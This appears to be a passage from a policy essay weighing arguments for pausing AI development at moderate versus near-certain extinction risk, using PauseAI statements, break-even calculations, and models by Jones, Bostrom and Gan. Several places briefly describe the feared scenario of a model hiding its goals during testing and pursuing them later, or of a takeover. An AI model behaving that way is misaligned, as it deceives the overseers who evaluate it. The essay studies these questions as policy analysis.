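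Companies may also race when it is bad for them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, built an economic model in which firms compete to develop AGI. Once the market is large enough, the firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Persuading a chief executive that AGI isn't worth achieving may therefore not be enough to make the company stop, which is a good reason to want a binding rule as well. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares the present race to several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates, and argues that their hurry isn't evidence that the horses contain treasure.

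Some reasons not to race don't depend on how dangerous the AI itself is. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that if superintelligence promised a decisive military advantage, a country's rivals would see its project as a threat to their existence and might attack it. The paper takes no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence. A government that put the risk from the AI itself at 2% would still have to consider the possibility of an attack.

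### What happens when a premise fails

The near-certainty case needs all of its premises, so an opponent has to defeat only one. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* shows how quickly doubt can add up. Its author breaks the path to extinction into five steps, each conditional on the ones before it:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligence | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align it | 30% |
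| Better alignment methods fail too | 30% |
| No narrow escape leads to a shutdown | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

These probabilities multiply to the essay's 2.6%. If both steps about alignment were 90% and the rest stayed the same, the result would be 23%, so changing one's mind about one premise makes the risk about nine times as large.

The essay also points out that assigning 90% to every step gives only 59% overall, well short of near-certainty. A commenter objected that errors across the steps are likely to be correlated. Multiplying is correct if each number is conditional on the earlier steps, as the essay says it is. But the commenter has a point about how people arrive at such numbers. Someone who expected ordinary training to work, and then learned that it had failed, should become less confident that better methods would work. Using 90% at every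 step ignores that and makes the risk look lower than it should.

Even so, a modest change to one assumption can bring the estimated risk well below near-certainty. One commenter on *The Problem* thought that AI might stay close to the human level for about three years before becoming clearly superintelligent, and that this would make a takeover look about a third as likely. That would reduce a 90% risk to 30%, which is still unsafe but too low to support the claim that whoever builds superintelligence will die.

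Some critics who reject the premise of near-certain extinction also reject the demand for a pause. In a discussion titled *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill put the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%. He preferred an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach that combines many technical and political measures, each of which helps a little. These included slowing the fastest phase of AI progress, but he rejected the view that stopping AI comes before everything else. Readers can reach a similar position without their own estimate of the risk, because one step of the argument fails to convince them. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that some of the premises of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "aren't fully explained".

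Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their demand for a halt needs near-certainty. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, they write that someone who can say only "maybe it's fifty-fifty" already has far more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response. A critic who argues them down from 95% to 50% has not given them a reason to abandon the halt. But the critic has weakened their answer to the problem of rivals, because in the model of the race, a government that expects its rival to build anyway has ten times as much to gain from joining in at 50% as at 95%.

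## The case for a pause from a moderate risk

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US wrote in *Cutting AI Safety down to size* (2024) that a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe "seems more than enough to me" to start trying for a pause. She thought that differences in p(doom) above that level generally don't affect what anyone should do. By 2026 her own estimate was far higher, but her reason for wanting a pause had not changed. She told Shapira that the risk was intolerable, and "not because I think it's more likely than not".

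The moderate-risk case is that a risk of roughly 5 to 25% is already enough to justify a pause. Campaigners defend it in three ways, often within a single speech or post. Elmore's 2024 post, for example, contains the 5% threshold, a complaint that the public doesn't want AI companies to disrupt its world, and a demand for safety guarantees. Each relies on a different rule, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

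| Argument | Claim about AI | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable risk | Building more capable AI has at least a few per cent chance of killing everyone | No industry may expose the public to such odds |
| Consent | A few companies are putting everyone's life at risk | Nobody may impose a grave risk on people who have not agreed to it |
| Ignorance | Developers cannot predict or control what more capable AI will do | Whoever builds something this dangerous must first show that it is safe |

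### Intolerable risk

The best-known version of the first argument is PauseAI's analogy of an aeroplane that its own engineers think has a 14% chance of crashing. PauseAI US gives a slightly higher figure in its profile on the volunteering site Idealist, where it attributes an estimate of "a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction" to thousands of AI researchers. This is probably the 16.2% mean from the 2023 survey. If so, the profile leaves out that the question also covered permanent disempowerment and that the median answer was 5%.

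Felix De Simone, the group's organising director, spoke at a rally outside the US Capitol in April 2026. In *A future worth fighting for*, he asked the crowd to imagine NASA putting astronauts on rockets that it couldn't steer and that had a 20% chance of blowing up. He said nobody in science, engineering or medicine would tolerate this kind of risk. Other campaigners say even a 1% chance of killing bystanders would be unacceptable from any other industry.

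The choice between these numbers does not matter much here, because hardly anyone would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing either. In WXXI's *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe* (2026), the radio host Evan Dawson made the same comparison with an estimate of only 2%, which he attributed to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He said he would never get on an aeroplane with a 1 in 50 chance of crashing. Fewer than one airline flight in a million has a fatal crash.

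In the aeroplane comparison, a passenger wants to know the chance of a crash if the plane takes off, which corresponds to conditional risk. The survey answers may also count futures in which nobody builds superintelligence, so they could understate this risk. But the comparison could make the risk seem more immediate than it is, because a flight takes a few hours and the survey figures may cover a century or more. Spread evenly over 100 years, a 14% risk is about 0.15% a year, or 1 in 660, though most of it would probably come around the time that someone first built superintelligence.

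De Simone's claim that no other field would tolerate such a risk is too broad. NASA lost two of its 135 Space Shuttle flights, or about 1 in 68, and doctors sometimes offer dying patients treatments that may well kill them. But the astronauts and patients know the danger, agree to it and hope to gain something from it. The claim is much more convincing if limited to exposing members of the public to such odds without their consent.

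Climate change is a harder case, because it does threaten people who never agreed to it. Critics of the 1% argument say that a 1% chance of global catastrophe from climate change is also plausible, yet very few environmentalists want to halt all industry at once. Campaigners reply that greenhouse gases do their damage gradually, so countries can cut emissions over decades, while a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone. That is a good answer, but it means that the case for an immediate halt depends on the danger being able to arrive too suddenly for a slower response, as well as on the size of the risk.

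The most common objection to the aeroplane analogy is that a passenger who stays at home loses only a trip. If humanity pauses AI, it forgoes whatever superintelligence might have done for it, including cures for diseases, and it still faces pandemics and wars. Someone fleeing a wildfire might sensibly board a plane with a 14% chance of crashing, because staying is also dangerous.

In Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, the host asked Elmore about the other dangers people would face during a century-long pause. She answered that rushing to build AI in time to deal with those dangers would be much riskier than the dangers themselves. She doesn't consider climate change a threat to human existence and thinks nuclear war is unlikely to be one. She thinks a synthetic pandemic could kill everyone, but that AI would be the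 most likely cause of one. She added that if aliens were certain to arrive in a year and kill us all, "maybe it would be worth a mad dash".

She may well be right about the other dangers. But her answer shows that 5% isn't a fixed limit for her, since she would accept a larger risk if the alternative were bad enough. She is comparing the risk of building AI with the risk of not building it, so she needs an estimate of both. PauseAI would keep almost all existing AI and most future AI legal, so researchers could still use narrower systems to look for cures. They would lose any cure that only a superintelligence could find, and deciding whether to accept that loss requires weighing benefits against risks, which a simple limit on risk was supposed to make unnecessary.

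A rule against taking any risk of extinction would forbid pausing AI as well as building it, because a world that pauses still has some chance of extinction, from a pandemic for example. *How reasonable is taking extinction risk* is therefore too quick to tell readers who accept no such risk that they can stop reading on the grounds that the heads of the leading AI companies have already said their technology could cause extinction.

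### Guesses and failure rates

Airlines know how often planes crash from many millions of flights, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so the 14% figure is only an average of opinions. According to Axios, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who runs his own company, has called any p(doom) a wild guess, though he also thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Critics of the 1% argument add that safety regulations normally rely on accident statistics, and that nobody has to accept a ban based on multiplying guesses.

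LeCun's objection weakens the aeroplane comparison, which gets much of its force from sounding like engineering. But a sensible passenger would still stay off a plane if its engineers said they had no idea whether it would crash. The objection also applies to low estimates of the risk, including those that critics use to argue that a pause is unnecessary.

People may treat the record so far as a substitute for crash statistics. Shapira suggested to Elmore that AI developers had gambled recklessly but won, and that society should perhaps "harvest our winnings" by keeping the models it already has. Elmore compared this to surviving 50 rounds of Russian roulette, which she said was "not impossible". With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, the chance of surviving 50 rounds is about 1 in 9,000, so anyone who did should start to suspect that the gun was empty.

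PauseAI doesn't think today's models threaten human existence, and expects the danger to come from much more capable ones. Surviving the early models therefore gives little information about superintelligence, though it would be strong evidence against a claim that every new model had a one in six chance of killing everyone. Elmore did argue that newly released models are dangerous in other ways, for example because someone could use one to make a biological weapon, and that a few quiet days after a release prove nothing.

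The aeroplane comparison also has a problem that better statistics wouldn't fix. A plane that might crash shouldn't carry passengers, but engineers can keep working on it. Governments usually let companies develop aircraft and medicines but require approval before the public uses them, whereas a pause would stop companies from even training a more capable model. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges argues that AI is roughly a normal science, though perhaps a more dangerous one, and that we should reduce its risks as we do in other sciences and engineering projects. Gyges is mainly answering people who think doom is almost certain, but the suggestion works just as well as an alternative to a pause if the risk of doom is 10%.

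PauseAI US also appeals to ordinary regulation. In a fundraising discussion by PauseAI US (2024), De Simone said he found it useful to compare AI with aviation and nuclear power when he talked to congressional offices. He and Gyges would both treat AI like other dangerous technologies, but they disagree about what that requires. To justify stopping the training itself, a campaigner has to believe that an AI could harm people outside the laboratory before anyone approved it for use. Elmore believes this because she thinks a model could hide its goals during testing and pursue them later. She also thinks the possible accidents get worse as training runs grow, because more capable models can do more damage to the society we depend on. If so, everyone on Earth is exposed to the risk while a model is still being tested.

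### Consent

"What right do the AI companies have to gamble with our lives?" De Simone asked at the Capitol. Airline passengers choose to fly, whereas people can't opt out of the risk from AI. That difference makes the aeroplane analogy a poor guide to how much risk is worth taking, but it strengthens the complaint about consent.

The complaint also applies when everybody agrees on the odds. Elmore told the Future of Life Institute that the heads of AI companies have a bigger appetite for risk than most people, and may expect AI to bring something like heaven, which would make a high risk seem worth taking. Someone else could accept the same 10% estimate and refuse the risk. In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, a critic claimed that PauseAI's position makes sense only if the chance of extinction is extremely high. Another participant replied by asking what chance of death people would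 accept "for a shot at immortality/utopia". People would give very different answers, and a developer who would accept 10% has no obvious right to accept it for everyone else.

The consent argument still works only if the risk is fairly large. Drivers put pedestrians at a small risk every day without their consent, and hardly anyone thinks driving should stop until every pedestrian agrees. A demand for worldwide consent would seem excessive if AI had a one in a billion chance of killing everyone, but it seems reasonable if the chance is 5%. The argument therefore depends on a rough estimate of the risk, though not a precise one.

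It also needs some way for eight billion people to decide together, since they will never be unanimous. The Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, a short profile that includes her own answers, describes the aim of PauseAI US as a pause until there is "representative oversight" and developers can proceed safely. PauseAI likewise wants provably safe AI and democratic control. Safety and democratic control are separate conditions, because a company could build a safe superintelligence without asking anyone, and voters could approve a dangerous one.

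Elmore has said she would "feel a lot better about moving ahead" if people first tried everything they could to make AI safe and humanity then chose to take the remaining risk in a truly representative vote. A vote wouldn't make the technology any less likely to kill people, so her answer suggests that she objects partly to who makes the decision, and that she would tolerate more risk if the public had chosen it.

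For now, campaigners rely on opinion polls to show that the public hasn't agreed to superintelligence being built. PauseAI US says 70% of Americans want a pause, and Elmore told Shapira that support for her group's platform ranges from 60 to 80%, depending on the question. These polls are decent evidence that Americans haven't consented, but weak evidence about people elsewhere, who would face the same risk. Congress couldn't consent on behalf of people in India or Brazil, either to building superintelligence or to going without it.

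The hardest problem for this argument is that a pause doesn't have everyone's consent either. A woman with a cancer that more capable AI might have helped cure hasn't agreed to wait, and she may die because others decided that she should. Elmore compares AI development to a speeding train with no brakes and asks why anyone would refuse to stop it first, since "maybe we restart it" later. A pause, unlike extinction, is reversible, which is a good reason to pause while people are deciding. But the woman's death would be irreversible too, and the reversibility of a pause doesn't settle how voters should weigh her life against the risk to everyone else.

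### Ignorance and the burden of proof

When the Future of Life Institute's podcast asked Elmore for the basic case for a pause, she began by saying that "we don't know what we're doing" and need time to learn how to control the technology, rather than by citing a probability or a poll. In the 2024 fundraising discussion, she called a pause the sensible next step for anyone dealing with "a powerful unknown", whatever outcome they fear most. People with very different worries can therefore support it.

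Developers' own statements strongly support the claim that they don't know how to control superintelligence. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios. LeCun's remark about wild guesses is a problem for the aeroplane analogy but not for this argument, because a risk that nobody can estimate hasn't been shown to be small.

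People disagree more about who has the burden of proof. Opponents of a pause point out that governments don't halt most new technologies, so whoever wants to halt this one should have to prove that a halt is necessary. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore rejected the idea that companies may build whatever they like until someone finds a huge, compelling reason to stop them. She thought governments should stop companies first, find out whether the technology is safe, and only then let them continue. She has also repeated the complaint that selling a sandwich involves more regulations than building AGI. We make sandwich sellers keep their kitchens clean even though any one sandwich from a dirty kitchen probably won't poison the person who eats it.

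When a listener to Dawson's programme asked whether a law had ever come before the harm it was meant to prevent, Elmore mentioned the moratorium on human cloning. It is a fair precedent for acting early, but few people felt they were giving up much when scientists agreed not to clone humans. It is easier to make developers prove their case when people lose little by refusing them.

Elmore suspects that politics explains why some people in AI safety have a p(doom) above 90%. She argues that libertarians need a near-guarantee of disaster before they can support interfering with a company, so they convince themselves that they have one. This didn't match the experience of one reader of her post, who had often heard people in the field say that a 1, 5 or 10% risk was enough to take AI very seriously. The reader named several people who had either argued this or given moderate estimates. One of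 them, Neel Nanda, replied that he had written his own post because he saw "lots of people making arguments for a far stronger claim than necessary".

Nanda's reply supports part of what Elmore observed, though it gives no evidence that libertarianism is the cause. The reader's examples also don't fully support Elmore's position, because someone can think a 1% risk justifies spending a career on AI safety without thinking it justifies stopping companies by law.

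Elmore needs a reason to expect harm from AI in particular, because ignorance alone can't justify a halt. Nobody knew what the printing press or the internet would do, and a rule against poorly understood inventions would have stopped both. Her main reason is that there are many more ways to damage a complicated system than to improve it. Society depends on many delicate balances that we barely notice, so a powerful change that nobody has fitted to our needs will probably upset some of them.

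The podcast's host objected that most technologies have turned out well. Elmore replied that new technologies often do harm at first, then people adapt and end up better off. With email, for instance, spam came early and filters improved later. But she said no earlier technology, apart from weapons, caused swings wide enough to threaten our existence. This argument is more convincing than her general claim about complicated systems, which would have made the internet look like a bad bet too. People may not survive their first serious mistake with superintelligence, so they may not get the chance to adapt as they did with spam.

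Developers may never be able to meet the burden of proof. Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a temporary moratorium would be extended by default, because he knows of no method that could strictly prove a new AI system safe. The main worry is that an AI might hide its intentions well enough to pass even a close examination. He also expects people with other motives, such as protecting their jobs, to keep a pause going once it starts.

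Elmore largely accepts this but draws the opposite conclusion. She told WXXI that it might be impossible to get assurances in advance that a superintelligence won't be deadly, and that "in that case, we shouldn't go ahead". She has suggested spending perhaps a century on the problem. Asked what should happen if 50 years of pausing brought no progress, she said it would be clearer that people should stop. She also thinks campaigners don't owe companies a list of criteria for starting again.

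Her comparison with sandwiches fails here. A café owner can look up the hygiene rules and follow them, but an AI company can't comply if it can't find out what would count as safe. A pause with no achievable conditions for ending it is a permanent ban in practice. That may be the right policy if superintelligence can't be made safe, but people who support a pause because they expect it to end should know that it might not.

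Campaigners could avoid some of this by asking for less than proof. Elmore told the podcast that companies owe the public "a reasonable guarantee of safety", a weaker demand than PauseAI's "provably safe". One supporter of the protests said a risk of about 1 in 10,000 for each new generation of GPT would be acceptable. Another commenter found that wild, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. A company could still meet this standard in principle, as it could Ellen's tiny risk threshold. To show that it had, the company would need tests that could catch a model hiding its intentions. If such tests existed, Elmore would have much less reason to say that we don't know what we're doing.

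## How much risk a pause must remove to be worth its cost

Lukas Gloor (2024) argued in *AI pause can be the best course of action* that a five-year pause would clearly be good if it cut the risk of AI catastrophe from 5% to 4%, even though more advanced AI could have saved some of the people who would die during it. Gloor put the actual risk at 70%, but he was frustrated that people spent so much time arguing about its size, because he thought the key question was whether pausing would lower it. He thought something had gone wrong if people believed a pause could make sense only when the risk was above 50%.

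His point applies to both cases for a pause. Pausing for five years because of a 95% risk is a bad idea if the risk will still be 95% at the end, whereas a 5% risk is a good reason to pause for a few months if researchers could remove most of it in that time.

### A break-even test

A rough calculation shows how large the reduction has to be. It counts only people who are alive now, and compares the expected number of lives a pause saves with the number it costs. A pause of T years is worth having if

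Δp × N > f × m × T

Here Δp is the fall in the probability that AI kills everyone, N is the world's population, m is the number of people who die each year, and f is the share of those deaths that advanced AI would have prevented.

About 8.2 billion people are alive and 62 million die each year. If advanced AI would prevent every death, a five-year pause would result in 310 million deaths, or 3.8% of the population. To break even, the pause has to lower the risk of AI killing everyone by 3.8 percentage points. That is nearly 40% of the risk for someone who puts it at 10%, but only 4% for someone who puts it at 95%.

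Gloor's own example fails this test if advanced AI would prevent all deaths (f = 1), because removing one percentage point of risk saves only 82 million lives in expectation. It passes if AI would prevent fewer than about a quarter of deaths.

An f of 1 is a very generous assumption about AI. To prevent every death, a superintelligence would have to cure ageing and disease, stop accidents and murders, and get its treatments to everyone as soon as somebody built it. Narrower AI could also produce some cures during the pause. The table shows how many percentage points of risk a pause must remove for smaller values of f and other lengths of time.

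| Length of pause | AI prevents all deaths (f = 1) | Half of deaths (f = 0.5) | A tenth of deaths (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 5 years | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 10 years | 7.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 20 years | 15 | 7.6 | 1.5 |
| 50 years | 38 | 19 | 3.8 |

A pause can't remove more risk than there is. If the risk is 10% and AI would prevent all deaths (f = 1), a pause of more than about 13 years fails the test however well researchers use the time. Elmore suggests a pause of perhaps a century. At 10% risk, that would fail unless AI would prevent less than about a tenth of deaths, because almost everyone now alive would die during the pause.

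The test overstates how many lives a pause would lose, because it assumes that the cures would certainly arrive if nobody paused. They would arrive only if AI went well. At a risk of 95%, the chance of that is 5%, so the expected loss from a five-year pause is about 16 million lives instead of 310 million, and the pause needs to remove only 0.2 percentage points of risk to break even. At a risk of 10%, the same correction lowers the break-even point only from 3.8 points to 3.4. In both cases, the pause must raise the chance that AI goes well by about 4% of its original value, from 5% to 5.2% or from 90% to 93.4%.

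Needing only a small reduction in risk is a large advantage for the near-certainty case. MIRI thinks safe superintelligence may take several generations of research, and even a 50-year pause would have to lower a 95% risk by only about two percentage points to be worthwhile. But people who think alignment is that hard may also doubt that a short pause would achieve anything, in which case even the 0.2-point reduction it would need could be too much to expect.

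The test also treats every death as equally bad. That is reasonable if AI would give everyone a very long life, because an 85-year-old who dies during a pause and a child whom AI kills would both lose centuries. If AI would add only ten or twenty years, the child loses far more, and a pause would need to remove less risk. The test also ignores the wealth people would forgo during a pause and any pandemic or war that a superintelligence might have prevented. It leaves out one reason to pause as well, the risk of a takeover that leaves people alive but powerless.

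### Wealth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. In his main model, society either uses advanced AI and faces the whole risk at once, or never uses it. Living standards grow by 2% a year without AI and by 10% a year with it or, in another scenario, AI immediately gives people infinite wealth.

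How much risk a pause must remove depends mostly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1, doubling someone's consumption improves their life by the same amount whether they start out rich or poor. When it is 2 or 3, there is a limit to how good wealth can make a life, and the average American is already fairly close to it. Jones calculated the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

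| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth isn't worth a risk above 7.1%. But suppose AI also halved the death rate, which doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. People should then accept a risk of about 30%, because longer life doesn't lose its value the way extra money does.

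Almost all of the moderate-risk range, 5 to 25%, falls between these figures. Someone with risk aversion of 2 or 3 should reject a 10% chance of extinction if AI offers only rapid growth, but accept it if AI would also double human lifespans. A campaigner who defends the moderate-risk case on these terms has to argue that AI won't extend life that much, or that people could get the same benefit later at a lower risk.

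Small changes in the assumptions can also have large effects. In a simpler version of the model, each year of using AI raises living standards by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 1, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one in three chance of killing everyone. With risk aversion of 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2%, the best choice in both cases is not to start. Jones says both yearly risks are "completely made up".

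Jones's model is about whether to use AI at all, so it can't settle whether to pause. A 20% risk might be worth taking if nobody could ever reduce it, but not worth taking this year if five more years of research would halve it. Jones acknowledges that the model leaves this out. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extended the model to decisions about pausing, and a correction to the code in August 2025 showed that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

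Besides delaying AI, society can spend money to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk was justified under most of the assumptions he tried, even when he gave no weight to future generations. How much to spend depends on how well the spending reduces the risk, and the effect of a pause is just as uncertain.

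### Waiting for a safer operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make people worry about superintelligence, but he has recently argued that long delays would be harmful. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He remarks that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people already die every day.

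He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it increases their life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true of any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%, still higher than any risk in the moderate range.

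A patient who needs surgery can also wait for a better surgeon, and a pause is a decision to wait. Bostrom therefore worked out how long to delay if safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted online for discussion gives these waiting times, among others:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
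|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The top row supports Gloor's point, because even a 95% risk is no reason to wait if waiting doesn't reduce it. The other rows give more support to the near-certainty case, because a higher initial risk makes a longer delay worthwhile at the same rate of research. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should hardly wait at all.

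But the model makes waiting look too expensive. Bostrom turned 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. The actual figure is 62 million out of 8.2 billion, or about 0.76%, because most people alive today are not yet old. In his model it is worth waiting as long as the remaining risk is above

(d − d₁) / (d + r)

where d is the yearly death rate now, d₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, Bostrom's death rate puts this threshold at about 19%. The actual death rate puts it at about 6%.

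Using the actual death rate instead of Bostrom's figures changes the best delay for much of the moderate-risk range. If the initial risk is 10% and research removes a tenth of the risk each year, it is best to launch immediately under Bostrom's figures but to wait nearly five years under the actual death rate. With an initial risk of 20%, the best delay rises from eight months to about eleven years. The delays based on the actual death rate should be somewhat shorter in reality, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older.

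Bostrom also tested other assumptions. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the delay that is worthwhile, and expecting life after superintelligence to be much better shortens it. Old, sick and poor people generally have the most to gain from an early launch because they have less time to wait or less to lose.

A more basic problem is how the model adds up lives. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could also stand for the fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, the 97% limit would allow a machine certain to kill 96% of people, provided the survivors got 1,400 years each. Few people would approve of such a machine, even if they would accept some risk to their own lives in exchange for living longer. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and concedes that many would disagree.

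### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of his calculation, and says the calculation doesn't by itself support any policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks this disclaimer isn't enough. He complains that Bostrom published the analysis that favours speed and postponed the one that might not, and that a powerful developer could use the paper as a reason to hurry. He also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He thinks most people would not accept a 20% chance, or even a 1% chance, of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

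Counting future generations greatly lowers the risk reduction a pause needs to break even, because extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a five-year delay would do most of them little harm. Suppose 100 billion more people will live if humanity survives, and their lives count as much as ours. A five-year pause that loses 310 million lives then has to lower the risk by only 0.3 percentage points instead of 3.8.

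Bostrom used far larger numbers in a 2013 paper quoted by Häggström, valuing a cut in existential risk of a millionth of a percentage point at more than 100 million lives. At that value, a five-year pause would break even if it cut the risk by about three millionths of a percentage point. It would hardly matter whether the risk was 5% or 95%, as long as the pause reduced it at all. But someone who thinks people lose nothing by never existing has no reason to set the threshold this low.

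Jones found that caring more about the future can also favour taking the risk. With risk aversion of 2 and infinite wealth, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend life, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too. For anyone who accepts the model, this is a strong argument against a permanent ban but a much weaker one against a five-year pause, which would only delay the longer lives.

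### Whether a pause would lower the risk

The argument so far assumes that a pause makes AI safer, but Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Developers might move to countries with fewer rules. Governments might exempt military projects, which would make AI research more secretive and more focused on weapons. The authorities who enforced the pause could become oppressive, or the pause could become permanent. If campaigners warn of a disaster that doesn't happen, fewer people may listen to the next warning. A commenter made the same objection to Gloor's post, and Gloor agreed that timing mattered.

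A pause by one careful company is the easiest kind to criticise. Anthropic used to promise that it would stop training a model above a certain level of danger unless it could be sure the model was safe. It dropped this promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company explained that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

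Anthropic has a commercial reason to believe this, but the argument is sound if its rivals would carry on. The argument doesn't apply to a pause that binds everyone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down without help from regulators. This supports the campaigners' demand for a law.

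The same problem arises between countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a rival six months behind. If the leader stopped, the rival would need about 12 months to catch up, because it could no longer learn as much by copying. The leader could therefore pause briefly without losing its lead. But Gan also found that some rules that made the leader's own AI safer raised the risk for the world, because they slowed the leader late in development, when the rival could catch up with very capable AI of its own.

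If both countries pause, each has to be able to discover a secret project in time to respond. This gets harder as the pause goes on because both countries keep adding computer chips, so a secret project that starts later needs less time to pass the point where everyone stopped. In Gan's example, the rival could catch up in 12 months if it started when the pause began, but in less than six months if it started two years later.

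Under these assumptions an agreement is worth keeping for about 19 months. It lasts about 32 months if inspections cost half as much, and isn't worth making at all if they cost twice as much. Governments that were nearly certain superintelligence would kill them would have less reason to cheat, but the countries in Gan's model don't believe that. Gan chose the numbers for illustration, so they are a poor basis for predicting how long a real treaty would last. Still, the five-year pause in the break-even test would require either limits on chips or much cheaper inspections than in the example.

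Stockpiled chips could also make the end of a pause dangerous. Developers who had spent five years buying chips and improving their algorithms might suddenly build much more capable AI once they were free to train again, and nobody would have had time to adjust to AI of intermediate ability. Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid this by also banning the largest computing facilities and research into better algorithms. Their pause would be much harder to enforce and would hold back a wider range of useful technology.

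*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a different answer. If a company's computing power quadruples during a one-year pause, it can then follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use many of the others for safety research. In Gan's scenario, a policy of this kind leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. But it works only if a regulator continues to limit how fast companies develop AI after the pause. Otherwise, they could use all the extra chips to race.

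Safety research may also make little progress while development is halted. On The Inside View, the host suggested to Elmore that researchers began making progress only once language models showed them roughly what advanced AI would look like. Elmore questioned whether they had made the progress they needed. She thought work on theory and safer designs might still produce results, especially if governments funded it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. She also pointed out that very few people were working on the problem before 2017.

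They would also have today's models to study during a pause, and perhaps many more chips to do it with. Gan's assumptions imply that if companies moved their development chips to safety research, they would halve the danger of a given future model about every four months. If they used all their chips to serve customers instead, halving it would take about 16 months. But Gan based these rates on other people's judgments about one scenario, and stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

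If AI would prevent every death and only people now alive count, a one-year pause has to remove about 14% of a 5% risk, 7% of a 10% risk, or 2% of a 25% risk to break even. If AI would prevent half of deaths, these figures are halved. Bostrom's scenarios assume that research removes 5% or 10% of the risk each year until AGI exists, and much more in the first few months afterwards. At the pre-AGI rates, a one-year pause now would fall short of break-even at a risk of 5%, come close to it at 10%, and easily exceed it at 25%.

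## What each case leads activists to demand

How much risk a pause removes depends on what it covers and how long it lasts, and the groups that want one ask for different things. PauseAI (2024) and Stop AI have each published a proposal to governments. MIRI's researchers describe a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and the website for Yudkowsky and Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a similar draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Holly Elmore, speaking as head of PauseAI US, explained on The Inside View what she wants from a pause.

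Most of these proposals measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Training GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion.

| | PauseAI | PauseAI US | Stop AI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training general AI more powerful than GPT-4 | Training AI more advanced than today's | All general-purpose AI at GPT-4's level or above, including existing models | Training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and research into better methods |
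| Who must agree | All UN members, though single countries should start | All countries, ideally through the UN | The US first, then China and Russia | The US and China first, then as many others as possible |
| When it starts | Now | Now | Now | As soon as governments will sign |
| What would end it | Knowing how to build AI safely and keep it under democratic control | Finding out that AI is safe | Nothing | Years of success in alignment research, and controls on misuse |
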